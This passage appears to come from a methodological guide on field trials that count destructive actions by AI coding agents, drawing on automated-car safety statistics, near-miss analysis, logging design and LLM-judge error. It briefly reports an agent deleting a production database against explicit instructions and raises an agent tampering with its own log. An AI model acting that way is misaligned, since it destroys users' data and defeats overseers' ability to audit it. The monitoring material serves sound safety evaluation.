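To project a trial's results to a larger population, a team multiplies the rate for each kind of task by the expected number of such tasks and adds the products. At the trial's pace, all 600 engineers would complete about 80,000 tasks in 48 weeks. If nine tenths of those tasks are routine, the agent's rates from the worked example give 72 destructive actions from routine tasks and 80 from production tasks, or 152 in all. If engineers come to trust the agent and half of the tasks involve production systems, the same rates give 40 from routine tasks and 400 from production tasks, or 440 in all. A team using a single overall rate of 1.9 per 1,000 would predict 152 in both cases.

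The margin of error grows along with the estimate. Ten destructive actions in 1,000 production tasks are compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per 1,000, so 40,000 such tasks could produce roughly 190 to 740. The calculation also assumes that the remaining engineers will use the agent as the first 300 did. The company has no rate for kinds of tasks that the trial didn't include, so it would have to run another trial or leave that part of the forecast blank.

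## Rare harms: how much use is needed and what near misses can tell

The forecast for the whole company used destructive actions, which happened often enough to count. The company will worry more about lasting data loss, which no backup can reverse. Suppose the agent took ten destructive actions in its 10,000 tasks and the engineers recovered the data every time. Zero lasting losses is good news, but the company still has to estimate how high the true rate could be.

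### The rule of three

If every task carries the same small probability p of a lasting loss, and the tasks are independent, the chance of completing n tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p is the rate at which so clean a record would come up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

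p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 10,000 tasks without a lasting loss, the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. That is a weak guarantee, because a rate just under the bound would mean about 24 lasting losses over the 80,000 tasks forecast for 48 weeks of use by the whole company.

A claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 tasks without a loss, which would take the 600 engineers roughly three and a half years. A single loss raises the requirement to about 474,000 tasks.

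The 3 in the formula comes from using 95% confidence. It rises to 4.6 at 99% and falls to 0.7 at 50%, so a supplier could quote a much lower bound from the same record by choosing a lower confidence level. The car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND. That report made this kind of calculation central to the debate about automated cars.

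### How many miles would prove a car safe

Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated cars would have to drive to prove themselves against human drivers. They took the US rates for 2013 as the benchmark and calculated the miles for three kinds of claim, all with 95% confidence:

| Claim about the automated cars | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
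|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, given a record with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years for 275 million miles and about 500 years for 11 billion. The figures in the bottom row come from

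n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the rate of the automated cars, and the two numbers stand for 95% confidence and 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. If the cars had 5% fewer deaths per mile instead of 20%, the requirement would be 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars.

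At the time, Google's cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, has now driven 271 million miles without a driver, enough to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. At human rates, it would have had about 58 crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, and it had 3. The size of the effect also helped, since a 68% reduction, as in the IIHS study, takes far fewer miles to detect than a 20% reduction.

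Deaths alone are still so rare that Waymo acknowledges it has not driven enough to detect a significant difference. Its total is close to 275 million miles, but driving that far without a single death would show only that the cars are no worse than the average for all US roads. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, proving that the cars had halved the death rate would take more than a billion miles. Waymo also drove most of its miles while running a public taxi service, so they do not refute the claim that nobody could have proved the cars safe before they entered public service.

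Another objection, from *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, is that Kalra and Paddock's reasoning considers only a car's miles, whereas developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road and already have some confidence in it. The post's question is how much the driving adds to that confidence. For the invented company, suppose the true rate of lasting loss is either 1 in 100,000 or 3 in 10,000. If the company was 90% sure of the lower rate before the trial, 10,000 tasks without such a loss make it 99% sure. If it was only 10% sure, the same tasks make it 67% sure. Including prior confidence is more realistic than starting from nothing, but the result depends heavily on it, and a supplier may well be more confident than its evidence supports.

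### Why 10,000 tasks count for fewer

The rule of three assumes that tasks are independent. The tasks in this trial were not, because each engineer completed about 33 of them with the same habits, the same permissions and often the same code. For example, if an engineer gives the agent access to a shared database on Monday, the agent probably still has it on Thursday.

Drivers differ in a similar way. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) analysed a year-long study of 100 cars. About 7% of the drivers had three or four crashes each, as well as many near-crashes, and about as many drivers had no dangerous event at all.

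The correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same factor used when randomising whole teams, but here m is the number of tasks per engineer and ρ is the correlation between tasks by the same engineer. With 33 tasks each and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 32 × 0.05, or 2.6. The 10,000 tasks then carry as much information as about 3,800 independent ones, and the upper bound on lasting loss rises from 3 to about 8 in 10,000.

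This is another reason to recruit more engineers instead of running the trial for longer. By the same formula, ten times as many tasks from the same 300 engineers would be worth only about 5,700 independent tasks, while ten times as many engineers with 33 tasks each would be worth 38,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because it works better for averages than for counts of zero. The company also can't estimate ρ for lasting losses when it has not had any. It can get a hint from how the ten destructive actions are spread across engineers. If six came from one engineer, the correlation is probably not small.

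Tasks by different engineers can also be linked, because all 300 engineers use the same model. If an ordinary event, such as a change to the company's folder names, triggers a fault in the model, many engineers could lose data on the same day. A trial with no data loss is only weak evidence against a shared fault whose trigger has not yet occurred.

### Near-crashes as a substitute for crashes

Road researchers also have too few serious events, so they study dangerous moments that ended well. FOT-Net calls these crash-relevant events: stretches of driving, typically 5 to 10 seconds long, in which the risk of a crash seems higher than usual. The handbook describes four ways to find them:

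- **By the driver's response**, such as sudden braking or a startled jerk of the body. This misses the driver who never noticed the danger.
- **By the safety function's response**, such as a collision warning. This misses whatever the function cannot detect.
- **By the situation**, such as being very close to another car and approaching it fast, whether or not anybody reacts. Aggressive drivers contribute more of these events, which is appropriate only if small margins do lead to crashes.
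- **By the driver's history**, looking for moments that are unusual for that person. Some will be unusual for harmless reasons.

After trying several versions, euroFOT combined these approaches to identify conflicts with a car ahead. It counted an event only if the warning sounded, the driver braked hard within five seconds, the car ahead was moving and the driver had not been signalling.

The choice of criteria greatly affects which events are found. FOT-Net cites two projects that searched the same recordings with different criteria. Each found hundreds of relevant events, but only 7 of the 596 found by one project were also found by the other. FOT-Net therefore sets no thresholds in its handbook and asks each team to choose deliberately and document its choice.

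### Do near-crashes predict crashes?

Guo and colleagues used the 100-car study to test whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. Drivers around Washington, D.C., used cars fitted with cameras and motion sensors for 12 to 13 months. Software flagged hard braking, swerves and short times to collision, and trained reviewers watched the video. They found 69 crashes with complete data, counting any physical contact as a crash, and 761 near-crashes, in which someone had to make a rapid evasive manoeuvre.

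The researchers set two conditions for near-crashes to be a good substitute for crashes. Near-crashes must have the same or similar causes as crashes, and the frequencies of the two must rise and fall together in different settings. The evidence on frequency was fairly good. Each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher expected number of crashes. But the ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with traffic density, road curvature and road surface condition.

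Guo and colleagues could not test causes directly, so they compared the factors present before crashes with those present before near-crashes and found none that appeared only before crashes. They also estimated how dangerous various factors were, first from crashes alone and then from crashes and near-crashes together. Adding near-crashes made the estimates more precise but consistently lower, so a factor that looks dangerous in the combined data is probably at least that dangerous.

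Knipling interprets the same data less favourably in *Naturalistic Driving Events* (2015). Across 54 precipitating factors, such as an object in the road, the share of crashes that began with each factor had a correlation of only 0.18 with the share of near-crashes that did. Single-vehicle events, including those involving parked cars and objects, made up 54% of the crashes but 7.8% of the near-crashes. Most of the crashes were also trivial, and only 12 of the 69 had police reports, so even a perfect match between these crashes and the near-crashes would not show whether near-crashes resemble fatal crashes.

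Knipling's best example is a study of trucks in which a sleeping driver was the main cause of only one of 915 dangerous events, or 0.1%, compared with 3.8% of serious truck crashes. A near-crash requires an evasive manoeuvre, which a sleeping driver does not make. The 100-car data show a similar pattern, with drivers reacting in 95% of the near-crashes but only 66% of the crashes. Knipling seems right that failing to react often causes the crash, although Guo and colleagues treat the reaction as what separates the two outcomes and not as a cause.

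Later work has not settled the matter. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value statistics to the 100-car data and found a severe discrepancy between near-crashes and crashes in which a car strikes the one ahead. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) graded 2,000 near-crashes from a larger US study by severity. It supports using near-crashes to study events of high and moderate severity, but leaves the most extreme crashes, for which researchers most need a substitute, to future research. Knipling does accept narrower uses, such as studying hard braking to learn about rear-end collisions in traffic.

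### Near misses with an agent

An agent trial produces several kinds of event that could serve as near misses:

| Signal | Example | What it leaves out | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused permission | An engineer declines a request to delete a shared folder | Actions for which the agent does not ask | Requests that were safe but unclear |
| Interruption | An engineer stops a run halfway | Harm while nobody is watching | Stops for convenience |
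| Reversal | An engineer restores an overwritten file | Losses that nobody notices | Changes of mind about sound work |
| Blocked action | The permission system rejects a command | Harm within the agent's permissions | Attempts that would have done nothing |

Refusals, interruptions and reversals are recorded only if an engineer reacts. During a long night run with nobody at the desk, these signals are missing when the danger is greatest, as when a truck driver falls asleep. The company should therefore also count risky situations directly, such as every command that would delete data with no recent backup, whether or not anyone or anything stopped it.

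A near miss needs a strict definition. McClafferty and Walker (2024), in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*, list four criteria for a near-crash: no crash occurred, nobody planned the manoeuvre that caused the conflict, someone had to take evasive action, and that action had to be quick. For an agent, the equivalent might be that no harm occurred, the task did not call for the action, the action would have caused harm if nothing had stopped it, and there was little time to stop it. If an engineer cancelled a deletion that the task required, that would not count as a near miss.

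Before using near misses as a proxy for lasting data loss, the company would have to show that they meet the same conditions as near-crashes. It could compare the steps that led to near misses with those that led to losses, for instance whether the agent had confused two folders or misunderstood an instruction. It would also have to show that engineers, kinds of task and versions of the agent with more near misses also have more losses. One trial with ten destructive actions and no lasting loss cannot provide this evidence. Several companies could pool their records, or a supplier could test the relationship across all its customers. Until then, near misses are useful for finding faults to fix, but a fall in their number does not prove that the agent has become safer.

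A more direct method is to estimate how often a dangerous event turns into harm. *Crashes and crash‐surrogate events* does this for driving, using a ratio of crashes to surrogate events that varies with the circumstances. The ratio predicted crash frequencies reasonably well, but the sample had only 13 crashes and 38 near-crashes.

In the invented trial, ten recoveries out of ten are compatible with up to 26% of destructive actions causing lasting loss (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). But the company can practise recoveries without waiting for the agent to delete anything. If it restores data from 300 randomly chosen backups without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1%. Multiplying that by 1 destructive action per 1,000 tasks puts the rate of lasting loss below about 1 in 100,000 tasks. The limit is nearer 2 in 100,000 after allowing for chance in the count of ten destructive actions.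 Reaching a limit of 1 in 100,000 by observing tasks alone would take about 300,000 tasks without a lasting loss. This method fails if the same mistake can destroy both the data and the backup, as it could if the agent has permission to delete backups.

### When engineers intervene for convenience

Interruptions are easy to count, but they are an unreliable measure of safety because engineers also stop an agent when it is slow, when they dislike its style or when they have thought of a better approach. If 190 of 200 interruptions are of this kind, a faster agent that halves those 190 will cut the intervention rate by nearly half without making anyone's data safer. Driving has a milder version of this problem, since drivers often brake or swerve harder than they need to, as McClafferty and Walker note.

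The number of near misses can fall while actual harm rises. Suppose, in another invented example, that the agent begins 20 destructive actions in the first four weeks of a trial and 20 in the last four. The engineers watch closely at first and stop 18, but by the end they trust the agent and stop only 10. Near misses have fallen from 18 to 10, while actual harm has risen from 2 to 10. The company should add the two together, which shows that the agent's behaviour has not changed, and also report the share of destructive actions that engineers stopped, which fell from 90% to 50%.

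The company could ask engineers to pick a reason whenever they stop a run, to separate necessary interventions from the rest. But engineers do not always know what they prevented. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers of automated cars analyse each takeover by a test driver to work out whether the car would have crashed. An agent trial can go further by resuming the interrupted run in an isolated copy to see what happens. Repeating this ten times would show whether the harm was likely or a fluke, provided the copy contains whatever the agent was about to damage. Where that is impractical, reviewers can judge a random sample of interruptions. McClafferty and Walker found that training and reference material made reviewers of near-crashes agree more often, so the company should write its rules down and have several people rate the same cases.

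### What a trial cannot cover

Some harms are too rare for any of these methods to measure. To show that an agent causes a catastrophe in fewer than 1 in 10 million tasks, the company would need to observe 30 million tasks without one, which would take its 600 engineers nearly 350 years. A supplier with millions of users might see such an event within days, but it would learn of the risk only after the harm had occurred.

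The trial is a poor way to measure deliberate misuse. The engineers are employees who agreed to take part and know that researchers read the logs, so few will try to make the agent steal customer records. Even if one did, a rate per 1,000 tasks would mean little, because attackers do not choose tasks at random and will reuse any instruction that works. The company learns more by having skilled testers attack the agent and recording how much effort they need to succeed.

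Scenario tests can cover part of this gap. Instead of waiting for a dangerous situation, testers build it and run the agent through it many times. They can then combine the results with what the field trial recorded:

rate of harm = (how often the situation occurs) × (how often the agent fails in it)

Suppose the trial shows that the agent meets a live folder and a backup folder with nearly identical names in 1 task out of 2,000. Testers build 3,000 varied versions of that situation, and the agent never deletes the wrong folder. By the rule of three, its failure rate in such situations is likely below 1 in 1,000, so this mistake should occur in fewer than 1 in 2 million tasks. The trial alone could not establish a rate nearly that low, but the estimate assumes that the agent behaves in the test as it does at work.

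Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, as simulated scenarios, with Waymo's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The study could not measure how often the software would cause kinds of crashes that human drivers do not, because it only used crashes between human drivers.

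Scenario tests for agents have the same weakness if testers base all their scenarios on mistakes that people make. Testers can use near misses from the field trial to partly check whether their scenarios are complete. If 12 of 40 near misses fit none of the scenarios, the testers have overlooked a good deal, and their bound covers only the dangers they thought of.

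## Data logging: from a question about behaviour to a usable record

The rates and near misses above all depend on the company noticing each destructive action. It has to decide before the trial what to record, because it can't go back after 12 weeks and log a deletion that the instruments missed.

### From hypothesis to sensor

FOT-Net's handbook advises teams to work backwards from the hypothesis. Some hypotheses already name a quantity, such as time to collision. Others, such as "The function will improve lane changing", are too vague to test, because no instrument measures lane changing in general. The handbook replaces this one with two statements that data can contradict: drivers will use the turn indicator more, and the car will issue fewer lane departure warnings. In the pilot, the team checks that each new performance indicator measures what it is meant to, gives the same result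 when someone repeats the measurement, and responds when behaviour changes.

An indicator is calculated from measures, and each measure comes from a sensor. Mean speed, for example, is calculated from the vehicle's speed, which can come from the car's internal network, a GPS receiver or a wheel sensor. These sources may give different values, so FOT-Net suggests putting the source in the measure's name, as in "speed_gps". It also counts questionnaires, and analysts who watch video and label what happened, as sensors. This is useful because it reminds the team that human judgement has an error rate too.

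The invented company already has its hypothesis, that the agent deletes data outside its task more often than engineers do, and its indicator, destructive actions per 1,000 tasks. No instrument registers a destructive action directly, so the company has to build the indicator from several measures:

| Measure | Sensor | Fields to log |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | Task tracker | Task number, engineer's code, group, start and end time, description written before the start |
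| Deletions and overwrites | Audit logs of the file system and databases | Time, command, items affected, their state before and after |
| Who or what made the change | Login credentials | Account, number of the agent run if there was one |
| Whether the task called for it | Human reviewer or automated scorer | Verdict, reason, reviewer's code, date |
| Whether the data came back | Backup system | Time of the restoration, items still missing |

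The company logs deletions where the data is stored, because the agent's own log would cover only one of the two groups. The company should also give the agent its own account before the trial starts. Coding agents often run under the engineer's login, and the audit log would then attribute the agent's deletions to the engineer.

Teams can add indicators during a trial, but they have to choose the sensors much earlier, and FOT-Net warns that agreeing on them can take many months. It recommends linking each sensor to a research question, so that anyone who wants to drop a sensor can see which analysis would become impossible.

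### Logging rules and the failures they prevent

The checklist in the FESTA Handbook includes a common timestamp for all data, because separate clocks drift apart. Cars can take the time from GPS. In an agent trial, the timestamps come from the engineer's laptop, the supplier's servers and the company's database. Suppose the laptop's clock is three seconds ahead of the database's. An engineer approves a deletion at 14:03:10 on the laptop, and the database carries it out one second later and records 14:03:08. In the combined log, the agent appears to have deleted the data before anyone approved the deletion.

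Missing data must not be recorded as zero where zero is also a real value. A speed of zero means the car is standing still, so FOT-Net's example uses −1,000 for "not available". Suppose the invented company's audit log fails during 2,000 of the 10,000 tasks and shows ten destructive actions in the other 8,000. The rate is then 1.25 per 1,000 logged tasks, but counting the unlogged tasks as harmless would lower it to 1.0. Even 1.25 is too low if the log tends to fail when something goes wrong, for instance when a runaway agent fills the disk.

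Under the checklist, data collection should also continue only with active confirmation that the system is capturing valid data. According to FOT-Net, past trials commonly lost data during uploading, and a well-tested procedure would have prevented nearly all of these losses. Teams should therefore set a maximum delay between recording data and checking them, and delete the original only after verifying the copy. The invented company could repeat the dummy deletion from its acceptance tests on every system each night, and alert someone if the deletion does not appear in the log by morning.

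Continuous recording is better than triggered recording if the team has the resources for it. A triggered logger saves data only when an event such as hard braking occurs, usually along with the preceding few minutes, which it holds in temporary memory. This saves space, but the team cannot later study events that did not set off the trigger, and it may lack ordinary driving for comparison. Video takes up so much space that some road projects have little choice but to use triggers. Agent logs are mostly text, so a company can usually keep everything. Anthropic found most of the incidents it disclosed in October 2026 by searching old transcripts, which it could not have done if it had saved only the runs that looked suspicious at the time.

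The team should keep the raw data in a read-only copy and have analysts work on a separate copy. If a company stores only the verdict on each task and later discovers that the scorer treated routine clean-up as harm, it cannot correct the verdicts.

The team should also log every change to its software. FOT-Net asks that a team be able to reproduce the exact configuration of any installation at any time in the trial, including start-up scripts and calibration files. Without that record, the team couldn't tell whether a jump in destructive actions in week 7 came from a new version of the agent or of the logger. Connected Automated Driving also asks projects to document outside events, such as roadworks, strikes and unusual weather, in enough detail for people who took no part in the test to analyse the data. In a software company, such events would include product releases, outages and reorganisations.

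To rehearse their work on the pilot data, the invented company's analysts should use a few days of logs to produce the table the company intends to publish, with a rate for each group. If they cannot tell an agent's deletions from an engineer's, the company still has time to fix the credentials.

### What to log for each agent run

In July 2025, a coding assistant made by Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change it. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, observes that investigators of such a case can establish that the agent acted, but may not be able to tell on whose authority it acted, which policy it acted under or what its reasoning was.

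One proposal for closing these gaps comes from Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their system stores eight things about every action:

- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that checked it, and their verdicts
- whether a person approved it, who that was and what the approval screen showed
- the command that actually ran
- what changed as a result
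- what the agent had read, and whether it was working in a test or production system
- the versions of the agent and its tools
- which other agent requested the action, if any

Storing the proposal separately from the command lets researchers count near misses, such as deletions that the model proposed but that never ran, possibly because a person or a rule stopped them. Separate fields also make the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched artificial test data for decisions by safety rules, every result from the structured log was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from a plain text search.

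An investigator works back from a known harm, but a trial needs the same record for the thousands of tasks in which nothing went wrong, so the log needs some extra fields. The company should log the agent's permissions even when the agent doesn't use them, because one of the denominators is the number of tasks in which the agent could have deleted something. It should log the versions of the model and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request). It should also save any edits the engineer makes to the agent's work and record how long each approval screen stayed open, since an approval after half a second suggests that nobody read the request.

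All of this belongs in the trajectory, the full record of one agent run with its inputs, steps, tool calls and results. It is less clear whether the trajectory should include the reasoning that many models write out before acting. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private material and some suppliers forbid logging it. Solozobov treats its absence as a gap. The company can count destructive actions without the reasoning, but the reasoning could help to explain them, for example by showing that the agent had confused two folders. Like an engineer's own explanation afterwards, it may be wrong about the cause.

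An agent with wide permissions might also alter its own log, so the company should store the log where the agent cannot write. Bindschaedler and colleagues add a hash chain, in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The full system adds 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, or about 100 megabytes for 200,000 tool calls. It also publishes fingerprints on a blockchain, but this is meant for disputes between organisations that have no mutually trusted referee. The system does not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder, so the company still needs the audit logs and the nightly dummy deletion.

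Engineers in the baseline group produce no trajectories, but the company can record their outcomes in the same fields as the agent's, using the same audit logs, task tracker and backups. Reviewers should judge both groups from those fields alone, preferably without knowing which group a task came from. If they read the agent's every step but see only the results of an engineer's work, they will find more harm in the agent's tasks even when the agent did no more harm than the engineers. They can read the trajectory afterwards to work out why the agent did what it did.

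### What tracing standards leave out

A company does not have to invent its own log format. The open-source project OpenTelemetry maintains common names for the data that software emits while running, so that tools from different suppliers can read one another's logs. Its list for generative AI, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, covers part of what a trial needs:

| Needed for the trial | In the conventions? |
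|---|---|
| Model and agent version | Yes, with separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered |
| Tool calls and their results | Yes |
| System prompt and conversation | Yes, but only if the company switches them on |
| Scores from an evaluation | Yes |
| Permissions in force | No |
| Approval or edits by a person | No |
| State of the system before and after | No |

The two model fields are helpful because a supplier can replace the model without changing its name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says software should record the optional fields for system prompts and messages only if someone opts in. A company that keeps the default settings could therefore finish its trial with no record of what anyone asked each model to do, even though it would have a precise count of the text the model processed.

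*The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a commentary by the software company TinyFish, also finds no field for permission or human approval. It argues that the conventions suit developers looking for bugs, while an auditor needs to know who authorised an action. A trial team needs both kinds of record. The team can add its own fields for permissions, approvals and system state, but if two companies do this separately, their logs may be hard to compare.

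The conventions are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release. A company should therefore use one version throughout a trial, because a field renamed between versions could look like missing data.

Suppliers' own formats also differ. Solozobov tested six common formats and could recover between 43% and 86% of seven properties of a decision, depending on the format. Reasoning was the gap common to all six. The test used one demonstration file per format, taken from Solozobov's own software, and one person did the classifying. The results give a company reason to test its own logs, but the test was too small to be a basis for choosing a supplier.

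### When the scorer makes mistakes

A person or a program has to decide whether each deletion was part of the task. People would need months to read 10,000 trajectories, so a company will probably use an automated scorer, often another language model. When the harm is rare, even a scorer that seems accurate can give a badly wrong estimate of how often it happens.

In the worked example about the mix of tasks, the agent took 19 destructive actions in 10,000 tasks. Suppose each was in a different task, and the scorer catches 80% of the real events and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks. It then flags about 15 real events (0.80 × 19) and about 100 harmless tasks (0.01 × 9,981). Only 13% of the 115 flags are real, and the apparent rate is 11.5 per 1,000 tasks instead of 1.9.

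The share of real events that the scorer catches is its sensitivity, here 0.80. The share of harmless tasks that it correctly leaves alone is its specificity, here 0.99. If the true rate is p, the observed rate is

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term is the real events it catches and the second is the false flags. Solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

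With the figures above, this gives (0.0115 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015/0.79 ≈ 0.0019, the true rate of 1.9 per 1,000. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests.

The correction works only if the company knows the scorer's error rates, and for rare events it has to know the specificity very precisely. If the company estimates the specificity at 98.9% instead of 99%, the formula gives 6 destructive actions. At 99.1% it gives 32, and at 98.8% it gives a negative number. To measure a false-flag rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless tasks, nearly four times as many as the trial contains.

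Having people check all 115 flags takes less work and removes the false ones directly, leaving 15 real events. The company then has to estimate only how many events the scorer missed. It can plant 100 destructive actions in copies of ordinary trajectories and count how many the scorer flags. If the scorer flags 80, its sensitivity is probably between 71% and 87%, so the 15 confirmed events imply a total of between 17 and 21. That range does not account for chance variation in the 15 itself.

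Planted events resemble only the harms that the company has thought of, so people should also read a random sample of the tasks that the scorer did not flag. This sample can catch harms nobody expected, but it gives a poor estimate of the total number of harmful events. About four real events remain among the 9,885 unflagged tasks, and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none of them. By the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with nearly 30 missed events among all the unflagged tasks.

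The company has to measure the scorer's errors separately for each group. If the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks done with the agent but only 0.5% of those done without it, the difference between the groups will appear 5 per 1,000 too high. That is ten times the largest increase the company was willing to tolerate.

### How well language models judge agents

Recent tests show that language models can judge whether an agent succeeded about as well as people can. In *iPrefBench* (2026), two people each labelled 50 runs by agents operating a phone. The model acting as judge agreed with them in 97% of cases on whether the agent had completed the task. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.94. *ClawTrack* (2026) compared a model judge with three experts who scored 50 turns of agents' work. Kappa was 0.85 between the judge and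 the experts, and 0.87 among the experts. Agreement was slightly lower on whether the agent had checked its results enough, because people differ on how much checking is enough. They may also differ on whether a task called for a deletion.

These figures do not apply to rare harms. A kappa of 0.94 with 97% agreement implies that successes and failures were about equally common in the phone runs. If a judge disagreed with people on 3% of the invented company's 10,000 tasks, it would make 300 mistakes while looking for 19 events. A judge that called every task harmless would agree with people 99.8% of the time but miss all 19 events, and its kappa would be 0. A company should therefore ask for a judge's sensitivity and specificity on the harm it wants to count, because a single agreement figure combines missed harms with false alarms.

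A judge can also err mostly in one direction. *iOSWorld* (2026) had several models score 128 phone runs that people had already graded. Agreement with the human grades did not increase with model size, and GPT-5.4 agreed much less than the other models because it systematically rejected runs that people had accepted. Replacing the judge halfway through a trial could therefore change the measured rate of harm even if the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

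Long runs are also difficult to judge because the judge has to follow how the agent reached the final state, sometimes over hundreds of steps (*OSWorld-Pro*, 2026). Most automatic tests check only the final state, so they may miss that an agent deleted a folder and then rebuilt it from memory.

For the human-checked sample, the company could copy the design in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), where three experts independently labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. The experts had the same instructions and record of database changes as the judge, so any disagreement came from differences in judgement rather than information.

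### Privacy in cars and in agent logs

Keeping complete raw data helps measurement but increases the risk to privacy. In road trials, the most sensitive recordings are video of the driver's face and GPS traces detailed enough to reveal the driver's daily movements. FOT-Net restricts access to these most tightly and advises against continuous audio recording. Some trials instead gave drivers a button that recorded a spoken comment for 20 to 60 seconds. Even ordinary measures can be sensitive, since a record of speed also shows who was speeding.

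An agent's log contains conversations and code. Engineers may paste in passwords or customer records, complain about a colleague, or ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask their manager. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain sensitive information. The FESTA Handbook acknowledges in its checklist that anonymity is very hard to guarantee for video and GPS data. The same is true of code, because colleagues can often recognise who wrote it.

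One way to protect people is to process the data before storing them. A car can look up the speed limit as it drives and save that instead of its position. An agent's logger could similarly save the fact that a run deleted 212 files belonging to another team, without saving their contents. But nobody can check the lookup later. Another option is to keep everything but encrypt it. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so that someone who investigates three events out of a thousand can read only those three. Whoever holds the master key can read all the events, so the protection depends on that person.

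A third approach is to show analysts only summaries. Anthropic introduced Clio, which works this way, in December 2024 to study how people use its models. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and a description for each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few people or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts can learn, for instance, that many people use a model to debug websites, without reading anyone's conversation.

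For the invented company, such summaries would be a good way to find out which tasks engineers give the agent and how the mix shifts over 12 weeks, but a poor way to count destructive actions. If the system dropped every group with fewer than 25 tasks, it would drop a group made up of all 19 destructive actions. If those actions were spread across larger groups, the group descriptions would probably not mention them. A summary may also repeat the agent's own account of its work, which can omit a deletion the agent did not detect. Aggregation also removes the links between tasks, so an evaluator could not see that one engineer accounted for six of the destructive actions.

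The company could use both. Most analysts would see only summaries and the outcome fields, while two named reviewers would read the full trajectories of flagged tasks and the random sample. Before engineers agree to take part, they should know this and how likely someone is to read one of their conversations.

### Questionnaires and interviews

Logs do not show what people intended or expected. When researchers need this information, FOT-Net recommends adding other sources and storing the answers like any other sensor data, with the participant's code, the date and time, and a reference to the matching log. Without these details, the invented company might learn that 40 engineers distrust the agent, but not whether those engineers had lost data.

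The timing of questions affects the quality of the answers. The checklist in the FESTA Handbook recommends collecting opinions on a fixed timetable so that participants don't have to rely on memory. It also recommends keeping questionnaires few and short, because long sessions remind people that they are being studied. A company can ask a single question right after an engineer stops a run and save longer interviews for the middle and end of the trial. In interviews, engineers might also mention things that no sensor records, such as using a different AI tool on a private laptop.

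Questionnaire answers cannot replace logs. The developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. But if the answers are collected independently, they can show how much the logs miss. Suppose the invented company's logs and scorer lead to 15 confirmed destructive actions, engineers report 10 in questionnaires, and 8 appear in both. The logs and scorer found 8 of the 10 that engineers reported, or 80%. If they also found 80% of all destructive actions, the total is 15/0.8, or about 19.

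Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method assumes the two sources are independent. They probably aren't here, because a conspicuous deletion is more likely both to trigger the scorer and to be remembered by an engineer. The true total would then be higher than 19, with the least conspicuous losses missing from both sources.

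## Who takes part and which tasks are included

Even a complete log covers only the engineers who took part in the trial and the tasks they brought to it. If these differ systematically from the people and tasks the company wants to know about, the result has selection bias. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it happens after people have decided to join. It makes the treatment and baseline groups alike, but both can still differ from the people who didn't join.

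Selection can distort a trial through the organisations that agree to it, the people who volunteer, the tasks they include and the people who leave early. The direction often depends on what someone stands to gain or lose by taking part:

| What is selected | How it happens | Measured benefit | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Companies with good backups and keen managers agree | Probably too high | Probably too low |
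| People | Enthusiasts join to get the agent | Probably too high | Unclear, since they know its faults but may give it more freedom |
| People | Enthusiasts stay away because they might lose an agent they already have | Too low | Unclear |
| Tasks | Engineers withhold tasks they do not want to do without the agent | Too low | Depends on the tasks |
| Tasks | Engineers keep risky work away from the agent | Unclear | Too low |
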